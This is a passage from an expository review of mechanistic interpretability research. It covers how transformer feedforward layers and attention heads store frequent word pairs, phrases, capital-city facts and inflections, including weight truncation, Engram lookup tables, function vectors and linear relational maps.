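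The values of token detectors resemble lists of common next words. The detector for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and one for "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district". Voita and colleagues found that the "weather" neuron also lowers the score of "weather" itself. For over 80 percent of token detectors, the value pointed away from the tokens that triggered the detector. This makes sense in a network that has to turn a vector for the current word into a prediction of the next one. It also casts some doubt on the view that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting words, although the evidence comes only from reading the values as scores over the vocabulary.

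Some neurons in OPT fire only within certain ranges of positions, regardless of which words are there. Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons do not fit the key-value account. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text.

Phrases are much harder to cover with dedicated neurons, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched EleutherAI's Pythia models for neurons that detect 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many neurons appeared to be nearly perfect detectors, firing on "social security", for example, but mostly not when either word occurred in a different pair. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases.

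The model can still identify the phrase by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each fire with strength 1 on "social security" and on a long list of other phrases, and no other phrase is on more than one list. Their activations then add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues observed this pattern in a Pythia model, where adding three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they tested. Sharing neurons among phrases in this way is called superposition. It works particularly well for two-token phrases because only one can end at a given position, so the model never has to identify two at once.

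The evidence here comes from probing, not from ablating the phrase neurons, but it does confirm how misleading a neuron's strongest activations can be. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors" among many other things. In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe".

### A frequent next word against an answer in the text

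A token detector that promotes "patterns" after "weather" stores a bigram, a pair of tokens that often occur in sequence. Bigrams can get in the way when the text calls for a less common word. In "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a natural continuation, but if Mary appeared earlier, "Mary" may be a better one. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built an artificial task that sets these two kinds of prediction against each other:

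1. Choose one of 65 characters as a trigger, and add a special "noise" token to the vocabulary.
2. For each training sequence, pick a random character as the answer.
3. Generate a sequence of 256 tokens using the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays. After every trigger, however, put the answer or the noise token, each with probability one half.
4. End the sequence with the trigger and ask the model for the next token.

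The noise token stands in for "the", because it often follows the trigger in every sequence. The answer changes between sequences, so the model can only find it by looking back at what followed earlier triggers. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had used the same task without noise.

A two-layer transformer trained on this task predicted the noise token about half the time, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feedforward layer after training, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer attended mostly to triggers followed by the answer, not those followed by noise. The feedforward layer had therefore learned the frequent pair, while attention had learned to find the answer. The model learned the pair much earlier in training than it learned to find the answer.

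### Why the feedforward layer learns the pair first

Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simplified model that has one attention layer and one linear feedforward layer, both starting from zero. Let *N* be the number of ordinary tokens and α the probability of noise after a trigger. At the start, the model gives every token the same probability, 1/(*N* + 1). A training step raises the score of whichever token came next and lowers the scores of the rest.

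Every training sequence ends with the trigger, so the feedforward layer receives almost the same input each time and its updates add up. After one step with learning rate $\eta_f$, its score for token *k* following the trigger is approximately

$$s_k \approx \eta_f\left(\text{share of sequences in which } k \text{ came next} - \frac{1}{N+1}\right)$$

With *N* = 65 and α = 0.5, the noise token came next in about 50 percent of sequences, and each ordinary token came next in about 0.8 percent. The noise token gains a clear lead over the ordinary tokens after one step.

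The attention layer starts by averaging over all positions in the sequence. This average is different for every sequence and contains only a faint trace of any particular token, so the updates reinforce one another much less. With *m* training sequences of length *T*, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem gives the following lead for the noise token and the size of the random error around it:

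| | Lead of the noise token | Random error, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer | $\eta_f\,\alpha$ | $\eta_f / \sqrt{m}$ |
| Attention layer | about $\eta_v\,\alpha / N$ | $\eta_v\left(\sqrt{(1/TN + 1/N^2)/m} + 1/m\right)$ |

At equal learning rates, the attention layer's lead is 65 times smaller in the example. A higher learning rate $\eta_v$ would enlarge the lead and the error by the same factor. Gradient noise, the random variation in the training signal, favours the feedforward layer because the number of sequences needed for the lead to stand out grows only logarithmically with *N* there, but in proportion to *N* for attention.

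A second theorem shows that once the feedforward layer has learned the noise, a further step, calculated for unlimited data, makes attention favour positions just after a trigger. Among those positions, attention favours the ones that hold an ordinary token.

The theory describes only a few steps of training in a very simple model. Frequent pairs are easiest to learn in a feedforward layer, but they can also be stored elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without a feedforward layer, the attention layer's value matrix learned both the noise and the answers, in separate directions.

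### Truncating feedforward weights

The study by Chen and colleagues set out partly to explain an odd result from Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*. They had improved a model's answers by discarding part of its weights, a method they call LASER. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each with a strength $\sigma_i$:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

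Rank reduction keeps the strongest terms and deletes the others. Each term generally involves all the neurons in the layer, so this differs from removing neurons.

On CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 13.3 to 24.1 percent after truncation in a single layer. The gains were largest for feedforward matrices in later layers, while truncating early ones made the model worse. Perplexity on the model's own training data rose from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. On the questions that only the truncated model answered correctly, the original had mostly given common words such as "the" and "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the deleted terms in place of the full matrix, it produced either common words of this kind or wrong answers of the right type, such as another language when asked for someone's mother tongue.

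Chen and colleagues repeated the operation on Pythia-1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in":

| Probability of the next word | the | Spain | a | southern | northern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 49.9% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| After truncation | 2.7% | 30.0% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.6% |

They tracked the same prompt through training. The model began to predict "the" after about 10 steps and learned "Spain" much later, which matches the order in the artificial task. The pattern was similar for 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model mostly predicted "the" until it began to favor the right name after about 2,000 steps. At 14,000 steps, truncation raised the probability of that name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the".

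This is good evidence that the deleted weights support common next words, but weaker evidence that truncation improves knowledge. "The" is a grammatical continuation of "Madrid is located in", yet a test that checks only the next token counts it as an error. Chen and colleagues note that the full model predicts "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of". Some of the gain on CounterFact may likewise come from suppressing function words, which moves an answer the model already had to the top.

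The experiment also doesn't show that attention stores the fact. Chen and colleagues class factual recall as reasoning from context because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in" rather than rely on the last word alone. But truncation keeps the strongest terms of the matrix and leaves the other feedforward layers intact, and any of these could supply "Spain". The result separates a common next word from a fact, but it doesn't show that they are stored in different kinds of layer.

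Truncation does not always improve accuracy either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7 to 82.3 percent, and the accuracy of two versions of Llama 3.1 fell by two to three points.

### Which trained part does the storing

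Deleting weights from a trained model shows what it came to rely on. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, instead left either the feedforward layers or the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained the rest. The query and key matrices determine which positions attention draws on. In another version, MixiT, attention mixed the positions in a fixed random pattern that did not depend on the text.

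In one test, the models had to memorise 262,144 random key-value pairs. The pairs follow no pattern, so a model can only store them. In another test, retrieval, the prompt listed up to 30 pairs and the models had to give the value of one key.

| Model | Pairs memorised | Bits stored per trained weight | Retrieval from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Feedforward layers frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
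| Queries and keys frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Fixed random mixing (MixiT) | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

Freezing the feedforward layers eliminated most of the memorisation but left retrieval intact. With fixed random mixing, the model still memorised two thirds of the pairs but could hardly retrieve anything from the prompt. Freezing the feedforward layers also halved the number of trained weights, which by itself would reduce what a model can store, but the drop in bits per weight suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

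Attention also contributes to storage. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8 percent of the trained weights, but the model memorised 31 percent fewer pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feedforward layers work together. The full model memorised every pair, so its capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per weight, which would make the contribution of attention larger.

On ordinary text, the model with frozen queries and keys came fairly close to the full model, while fixed random mixing did clearly worse. The memorisation test resembles learning arbitrary facts more than learning grammar, and it doesn't show where a model would store a pattern that extends to new words.

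### Phrase lookup in an explicit table

If feedforward layers spend part of their capacity on fixed phrases, a designer could move that work into an actual table. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with Engram, a module it introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). At each position, Engram works as follows:

1. It replaces each token by a standard form, so that variants such as "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
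2. It takes the sequences of tokens that end at the current position.
3. Several hash functions (fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number) select rows from large tables of trained vectors, and Engram joins these into one vector.
4. A gate compares this vector with the residual stream and determines how much of it to add.

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the model can look up "social security" without using neurons to detect the phrase. The gate is needed because the lookup does not use the wider context.

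*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a language model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, divided equally between the second and fifteenth blocks. The model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens. Each of the two blocks has 24 tables of about 16 million rows, and the model reads one row from each table per position. It can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory in advance because the row numbers depend only on the text.

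According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gates in the original Engram model open for local patterns such as multi-token names and fixed phrases. Gurnee and colleagues traced the same sort of material to overlapping neurons in early layers. An open gate shows that the looked-up vector gets through, but not how much the prediction depends on it. DeepSeek reports dropping only one component from the design, a short convolution that blended the looked-up vectors of nearby positions, because it gave too little benefit to justify the added complexity. A Qwen model with the same kind of memory keeps the convolution.

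Engram shows that exact lookup can take over some lexical work. Feedforward layers in ordinary models may not use the same method, because training could find a different solution when no table is available. The table is also limited in how it handles word forms. It can hold a useful vector for "walk" followed by "ed", but it has no trained entry for a newly invented verb. The hash functions still return rows for that verb, but these contain values learned from other phrases, so the gate has to suppress them while the rest of the network works out the past tense.

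## Past tense, capital letters and capital cities as an added vector

Forming the past tense of a new verb takes an operation that works on many verbs. Adding a fixed vector is about the simplest such operation. The idea goes back to word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors from text. Subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the vector for "Athens" gives roughly the step from any country to its capital, so adding the result to the vector for "China" should lead to "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues looked for such steps inside language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

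### From Poland to Warsaw

The experiments used three tasks, and the model saw one worked example before each question. In the first task, it had to name the capital of a country. In the second, it had to answer with a word that appeared in the prompt only in lower case, and capitalize the first letter ("silver" to "Silver"). In the third, it had to supply the past tense of a verb, as in "Today I abolish. Yesterday I".

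Merullo and colleagues applied vocabulary reading to the residual stream at the last position, layer by layer, and described three stages:

1. **Argument formation.** The word that the question is about rises to the top of the ranking. For the capital of Poland, this word is "Poland".
2. **Function application.** "Warsaw" replaces "Poland" at the top.
3. **Saturation.** "Warsaw" stays there through the remaining layers.

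A verb goes through the same stages. The top token is "abolish" at first, and "abolished" replaces it in one of the last layers. The replacement typically happens at a feedforward layer. For a capital city, for example, the top token is "Poland" before the layer adds its output and "Warsaw" afterwards.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked the probabilities of the country and the capital rather than their ranking. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, and 225 prompts about capitals, none with a worked example. The country's probability became noticeable at layer 9. In layer 10, it was still higher than the capital's after attention added its output, but the capital's was higher after the feedforward layer added its own. These results agree well with the first two stages.

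In the last two layers, during the third stage, the country and the capital both became much less likely. This drop isn't visible in a ranking if the capital stays on top. Lv and colleagues traced it to attention heads that add frequent tokens such as "and" and "a", and to a final feedforward layer that pushes the prediction towards an average token. When they suppressed both effects, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53 to 25.93 percent.

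The stages do not always occur in the same order, either. *MicroLens* (2026) examined Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, on questions that name a city and ask for the capital of the state or country containing it. The state became readable before its capital in 92 percent of the 25 American questions. In 77 percent of the 51 questions about other countries, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier, as would happen if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. These questions take two steps where "the capital of Poland" takes one, so the results narrow the scope of the three-stage description but do not contradict it.

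### Why one vector can serve many countries

A toy example helps to separate what the added vector contains from what it doesn't. Suppose the output matrix holds (2, 0, −1) for *Poland*, (2, 0, 1) for *Warsaw*, (0, 2, −1) for *China* and (0, 2, 1) for *Beijing*. The first two coordinates identify the country, and the third separates capitals from countries. The residual stream is (2, 0, −1) after attention has brought in Poland, and the feedforward layer adds *o* = (0, 0, 2). (The numbers are invented, as before.)

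| | Poland | Warsaw | China | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the layer | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Change from *o* | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Score after the layer | 3 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

If the residual stream is (0, 2, −1) instead, adding the same *o* changes the output from "China" to "Beijing". Since *o* raises the scores of both capitals by the same amount, it can't determine which one the model outputs. The model outputs "Warsaw" for Poland because the residual stream already gave "Warsaw" a higher score than "Beijing".

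This complicates the idea that the feedforward layer retrieves a fact at this point, because the more countries one vector works for, the less it can contain about any of them. The link between Poland and Warsaw has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier layers or the arrangement of the word vectors. For verbs, the vector would favour past forms in general, while the residual stream favours forms of "abolish".

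### Moving the vector to unrelated text

To test how general the vector is, Merullo and colleagues took a feedforward output from a single prompt in GPT-2 Medium and used it on text that contained no question. This text repeated a short list of unrelated words, so the model would normally continue with the next word on the list, such as a country's name. They replaced the feedforward outputs in layers 18 to 23, the last six, with the vector and checked whether the model now produced that country's capital.

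The target became the top token in 21.3 percent of cases for capital cities, 53.5 percent for uppercasing and 7.8 percent for past tense. These rates are far from reliable, but the test is strict. The text contains no hint of the task, and the vector comes from one example and has to override a strong tendency to repeat the list. The last six feedforward layers also could not retrieve anything about the particular word, because they all now had the same fixed output.

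Uppercasing may have worked best because a word's input vector is usually closer to its capitalised version than to its inflected forms, as Shravan found. Adding a vector that favours capitalised tokens would then pick out the right word from its competitors more easily than adding one that favours past tenses. Nobody has tested this explanation on the transplant.

The correct past form also moved up the ranking of possible next tokens, for both regular and irregular verbs. A vector that only favoured the letters "ed" would not help with "went", so this one seems to encode something closer to past tense itself. Subtracting the uppercasing vector turned words into lower case. This favours the arithmetic interpretation, because if the vector were only a signal that later layers recognise, there would be little reason to expect subtracting it to reverse the operation.

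The results in GPT-J were weaker. One possible reason is that GPT-J runs attention and the feedforward layer in parallel, so the feedforward layer cannot use what attention adds in the same block. A larger model may also spread the change over more layers, so no single layer's output would contain all of it.

Merullo and colleagues removed every verb whose present and past forms start with the same token, which left 1,567 verbs. This excludes verbs such as "walk" if the tokeniser splits off the "ed". The experiment therefore tests how the model chooses a whole inflected form from its vocabulary, not how it adds a separate "ed". The model could also have met the remaining forms many times in training, unlike the forms of a newly invented verb, for which a general operation would be most useful.

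### What the feedforward layer receives

Lv and colleagues used a form of patching to trace where the country comes from, and found two attention heads in GPT-2 small with a strong effect on the answer. Both attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the last position. One of them, in layer 9, also holds part of the link between countries and capitals in its weights. When the researchers applied these weights to a country's vector and read the result as tokens, correct capitals were among the top five, even when they used the country's vector from before the first layer.

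They then approximated each feedforward output at the last position by a simple formula:

$$\tilde m = b + \sum_h w_h\, a_h + w_r\, x$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of attention head *h* in the same layer, *x* is the residual stream before the layer, and the weights $w_h$ and $w_r$ are single numbers. The vector *b* is the same for every prompt. The formula can rescale the attention outputs and add a constant, but it can't store a list of countries and capitals. When Lv and colleagues replaced the real outputs with these approximations, the average score of the correct capital was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other. This is good evidence that, on these prompts, the feedforward layers at the last position don't look up the individual country. It doesn't rule out a lookup by feedforward layers at the position of the country's name.

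The evidence that the constant vector *b* points from country to capital is limited. For layer 10, Lv and colleagues projected *b* onto the plane through the output vectors of the country and the capital. The projection had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the step from country to capital, where 1 means the same direction. But a random direction in a plane would score at least that high about one time in ten. The layer's whole output scored only 0.361. A similar test in GPT-2 large gave 0.821 for the constant vector, which makes a coincidence less likely.

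Reading the output of the layer-10 feedforward layer as vocabulary, on its own, gave both the country and the capital a probability of zero, even though adding that output put the capital ahead of the country. A vector that moves from countries to capitals in general need not resemble any particular capital, so its effect is easy to miss with this method.

### Copying a word or producing a new form

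The added vector is useful only if the answer differs from what the prompt already contains. Merullo and colleagues tested this by removing feedforward layers and comparing tasks where the exact answer appeared in the prompt with tasks where it did not, such as producing "Silver" when the prompt had "silver". Performance fell much more on the second kind. The contrast also appeared in BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters.

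They interpret this as a division of labour in which attention retrieves from the context and feedforward layers retrieve from what the model learned in training. The second category is broad enough to include both Warsaw and the capital S in "Silver", which few people would call a piece of knowledge. The ablation separates copying from everything else, but it doesn't separate grammar from facts.

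Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, found a similar contrast between English and Chinese. English changes the verb in "Now I visit. Yesterday I also visited", while the Chinese equivalent repeats it unchanged. They took 62 regular verbs that are single tokens in both languages and removed the feedforward outputs in the last layers of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained on both.

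| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form scores above present form | 97.44% | 47.44% |
| English: past form is the top token | 58.06% | 17.74% |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top token | 25.08% | 24.19% |

An accuracy of 47 percent is about what guessing between the two forms would give. But in the example Zhang and colleagues show, "visited" fell by only one place, and forms such as "visit" and "visits" moved to the top. So the late feedforward layers were necessary for choosing the tense in this test, but the rest of the network could still supply the verb.

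The Chinese result is a weaker control than it looks. The model got only about a quarter of the Chinese sentences right to begin with, and the task there was to repeat a word. English sentences that also repeat the verb would be a closer comparison, because the difference may lie between copying and changing a word, not between the languages. (The paper elsewhere gives starting values of 96.77 percent for English accuracy and 25.81 percent for Chinese, so the exact figures are a little uncertain. None of this affects the large drop in English.)

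Attention also contributed to tense. Two heads in layer 19 favoured past-tense words in general, including "was" and "were". When Zhang and colleagues removed these heads, the correct past form kept roughly the same rank, but present forms rose by 83 places on average. Other heads, in layer 21, promoted the particular verb in all its forms, along with words of similar spelling or meaning. Removing these lowered the past forms by 142 places, the present forms by 221 and the Chinese verbs by 202.

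In this model, the push towards the past tense starts before the heads in layer 21 promote the verb. These two stages occur in the opposite order in GPT-2, but the order doesn't change the sum of their contributions. The result also means that attention can provide some of what Merullo and colleagues found in feedforward outputs.

### How the model knows which operation to apply

"Poland" could call for a capital, a language or a currency. When the prompt contains worked examples, something has to turn them into a signal for the right operation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such a signal in a few attention heads. Their procedure in GPT-J was as follows:

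1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten worked examples each, and average every attention head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show a consistent relation.
3. Insert one head's average output from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Select the ten heads with the largest effect across 18 tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

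The sum is the function vector for that task. The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the residual stream at layer 9 of 28 on prompts with no examples. Without the vector, GPT-J got 5.5 percent right on average across six tasks, including the five below. They also built substitute vectors that match the function vector only in the scores they produce for vocabulary tokens.

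| Task | Function vector | Substitute matching its top 100 tokens | Substitute matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capital letter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Opposite | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Plural noun | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Past tense was the weakest task, as in the transplant experiment, even though Todd and colleagues included only words that GPT-J handled correctly with ten examples. The past-tense function vector gives high scores to past-tense words such as "received", "changed" and "killed", yet a substitute vector favouring the same words achieved almost nothing. So later layers use something in the vector that a list of tokens doesn't capture.

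The vectors also work at different depths. Function vectors have their strongest effect in early and middle layers and almost none in late ones, while the feedforward vectors of Merullo and colleagues work in late layers and have little effect in early ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out, whereas the late-layer vectors are more like the word2vec difference itself.

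The two findings come from separate experiments, but they could fit together as one sequence, in which attention heads extract a signal for "past tense" or "capital" from the examples and a late feedforward layer then adds the corresponding vector. Todd and colleagues looked for the signal only in attention heads and did not establish which later layers respond to it. In a prompt without examples, the signal presumably comes from words such as "capital of". *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not explained why training leads transformers to this kind of arithmetic.

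### Meaning and spelling in different directions

Finding a country's capital and changing a word's form could both involve adding a vector, but use different parts of the residual stream. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) investigated this in Llama 2 7B in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They started from two kinds of attention head known from earlier work. Concept heads copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text, and token heads copy its exact tokens. A head's weights determine what it extracts from a vector, so the researchers added up the weights of the 80 strongest heads of each kind to get one matrix for meaning and one for spelling.

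With *L* as one of these matrices, they tested whether

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

was closer to $L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$ than to any other word in the task. With the concept matrix, the nearest word was correct 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original vectors. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five worked examples.

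The token matrix worked better for changes in spelling, such as taking the change from "code" to "coding" and applying it to "dance". Plural nouns worked with both matrices, while verbs ending in -s, such as "searches", worked only with the token matrix. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the verb ending mostly reflects agreement, whereas a plural noun also differs in meaning from the singular. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix did better than the combined weights of all attention heads.

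This is the most direct evidence so far that the same kind of arithmetic can work on different representations. Facts about capital cities are easiest to recover from directions associated with meaning, and many word forms from directions associated with spelling. Plural nouns appear in both, so facts and grammar are not cleanly separated.

The test also measures only geometry and doesn't change what the model predicts. The right word has to be picked out only from the words in the task, not from the whole vocabulary. The matrices come from attention heads, so the result doesn't show that feedforward layers write into the same directions. The project page for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* raises the possibility that the vector from Athens minus Greece is the same one Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2's feedforward layers. Comparing the two directly would require finding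 both in the same model.

### Relations that one vector cannot express

Some relations rule out a fixed vector on mathematical grounds. Suppose that adding *v* to "big" gives "small". "Big" is also the opposite of "small", so adding *v* again should lead back to "big":

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

If adding the same vector turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", the vector would have to be zero and the two words would be identical. Todd and colleagues use this argument to show that their function vectors can't simply be word2vec differences, because one of them produces opposites in 48 percent of cases. Nonlinear computation in later layers can move "big" and "small" in different directions in response to the same vector.

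Relations with several right answers are also a problem, since Merullo and colleagues found the added-vector mechanism only in one-to-one relations. Their results for noun plurals were mostly negative, even though inflection is largely one-to-one.

Todd and colleagues got 47 percent of plural nouns right with a function vector in GPT-J, and Feucht and colleagues recovered plurals by vector arithmetic in Llama 2. So language models represent the plural in an orderly way, and the negative result may apply only to the late feedforward vector. Adding a single vector may also be too simple for word forms in general, since Xia and Kalita found that addition alone fails to reproduce morphology.

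## How far a suffix behaves like a rule and a fact like a list entry

Adding a vector is only one form a general operation could take. Whatever its form, the operation counts as a rule if one short description covers many words, including words that were not in the model's training data. A list has a separate entry for each item and covers nothing else.

### Counting what has to be stored

Suppose a model already has vectors for 1,000 regular verbs and their past forms and only has to link them. A list needs about 10 bits per verb to pick out one of the 1,000 past forms. The rule is "add -ed", with a few spelling adjustments (*baked*, *carried*, *stopped*).

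| | 1,000 regular verbs | 200 capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| As a list | 1,000 entries of 10 bits, about 10,000 bits | 200 entries of 7.6 bits, about 1,500 bits |
| As a rule | One suffix and a few adjustments | No rule available |
| Cost of one more item | Nothing | Another entry |

Some capitals, such as Mexico City and Kuwait City, follow from the country's name, but most need their own entries. So do irregular past forms like *went*.

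A large model has ample room for both lists. At the 2.98 bits per weight that Dong and colleagues measured, the links between 1,000 verbs and their past forms would fit in about 3,300 weights. A large model therefore doesn't need to find the rule to save space, and one that inflects 1,000 familiar verbs correctly may have memorised them.

### Linear relational decoding

One way to look for a rule is to check whether a simple formula can stand in for the network. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried this on prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the residual stream at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and *o* the final vector, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function *o* = *F*(*s*). Close to a particular subject $s_i$, a straight-line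 approximation is

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The matrix $J_i$, called the Jacobian, records how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of the input changes. Averaging over eight subjects with the same relation gives a single formula for that relation:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

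LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The bias *b* is the same for every subject. The number β corrects *W*, which on its own underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. In GPT-J, setting β to 2.25 instead of 1 raised the average score from 43 to 59 percent.

That score, which Hernandez and colleagues call faithfulness, is the percentage of new subjects for which the formula and the full model share the same top token. The team tested 47 relations, using only the pairs that the model got right. Faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of them. In GPT-J it was 92 to 93 percent for superlatives, depending on the wording of the prompt, 84 to 87 percent for capital cities and 41 to 46 percent for people's occupations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method got above 6 percent, although GPT-J could name 69 of them.

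The researchers also ran the formula backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final vector *o′* of a guitarist, worked out the change in *s* that should produce it, and added this change to the subject's vector:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of *W* that keeps only its strongest directions. The answer changed as intended in 81 percent of cases on average, so the formula captures something the model uses.

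Multiplying by a matrix can capture some relations that adding a fixed vector can't, such as opposites. A matrix that flips the sign of one coordinate can turn "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big".

### A linear map can hold a list

Capital cities are a standard example of arbitrary facts, yet they score nearly as high as superlatives. Linearity can't be what separates rules from lists, and a little algebra explains why. Take any subjects whose vectors $s_1, \dots, s_n$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, pair them with any objects you like, and set

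$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i\, s_i^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W s_j = o_j$$

This matrix is a list with *n* entries, and it is linear. Vectors with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 2 7B, allow 4,096 such pairs.

Hernandez and colleagues built each map from only eight subjects and tested it on others, so they did not fit a list of the tested facts. The model's weights could still contain such a list. It could be in a linear part of the network, such as the attention head in which Lv and colleagues found links between countries and capitals, or earlier layers could have added the capital to the country's vector before the point where the map starts.

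Good evidence suggests that earlier layers do at least some of this work. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the subject's input vector, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was much lower. They also gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model gave the true answer 2 percent of the time. Applying the map to the vector at the last mention of "England" produced the true answer 54 percent of the time. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on 80 percent of the subjects and tested them on the rest. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, probes on the best layers scored from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people.

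Recalling a capital could therefore take two steps. An entry specific to Poland adds information about Warsaw to the vector for "Poland", and a general operation then reads the capital from that vector. Only the second step, which the linear map tests, resembles a rule.

### Suffixes without the constant

Xia and Kalita applied the method to the word pairs of BATS and tested whether the map still works without its constant part *b*. In GPT-J, they predicted the final vector in layer 27 from the subject's vector in one of layers 3 to 9, using the best starting layer for each relation. They then ran similar tests on Llama-7B.

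| Faithfulness | *W* alone | *W* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-J, other relations | 40% | 61% |
| Llama-7B, plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | 56% | 68% |
| Llama-7B, colours of things | 19% | 70% |

Plurals in the four languages scored well below the English average for morphology, but they depended much less on *b* than colours did. Adding *b* to the subject's vector without using *W* scored 45 percent on colours.

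The number of possible answers, and not only the type of relation, helps explain why grammar seems to work by multiplication and facts by addition. The constant *b* pushes the output towards the same tokens for every subject, which helps most when there are few possible answers, as with colours. Xia and Kalita counted the different first tokens among the correct answers and found 47 for plural nouns, 13 for people's nationalities and only 4 for words formed with *over-*, presumably because most of those answers begin with "over". In morphology, the relations with a prefix were the ones that benefited from *b*.

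The 90 percent also includes some easy successes. The test compares only the first token of the answer, so if the tokeniser splits a word before its suffix, the map merely has to return the word it was given. A check of the outputs of *W* shows how much this could matter:

| | Full form | Bare stem | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Nouns in *-tion* | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Nouns in *-ness* | 7 | 35 | 6 |

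The result is convincing for plurals and weak for *-ness*. The plurals include irregular ones, such as "children" from "child" and "women" from "woman", so the map does more than attach an *s*. It seems to move a noun's vector towards "plural", and the output matrix then supplies the particular form. An irregular form such as "children" still needs its own vector in that matrix, but the operation that leads to it can be the same as for regular nouns.

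### Why adding a vector fails in one study and works in another

Xia and Kalita also tried two purely additive formulas. One added *b* to the subject's vector, and the other added the average difference between final vectors and subject vectors. Neither could reproduce morphology. Yet Merullo and colleagues promoted past tenses by transplanting a single feedforward output. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

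| | Transplanted vector | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Last position, in the last 6 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers | Last token of the subject, in layers 3 to 9 of GPT-J's 28 |
| What it replaces | Six feedforward outputs | Everything from there to the final vector |
| Prompt | A repeated list of unrelated words | Worked examples of the relation |
| Success | The past form becomes the top token, or at least moves up the ranking | The top token matches the model's own |

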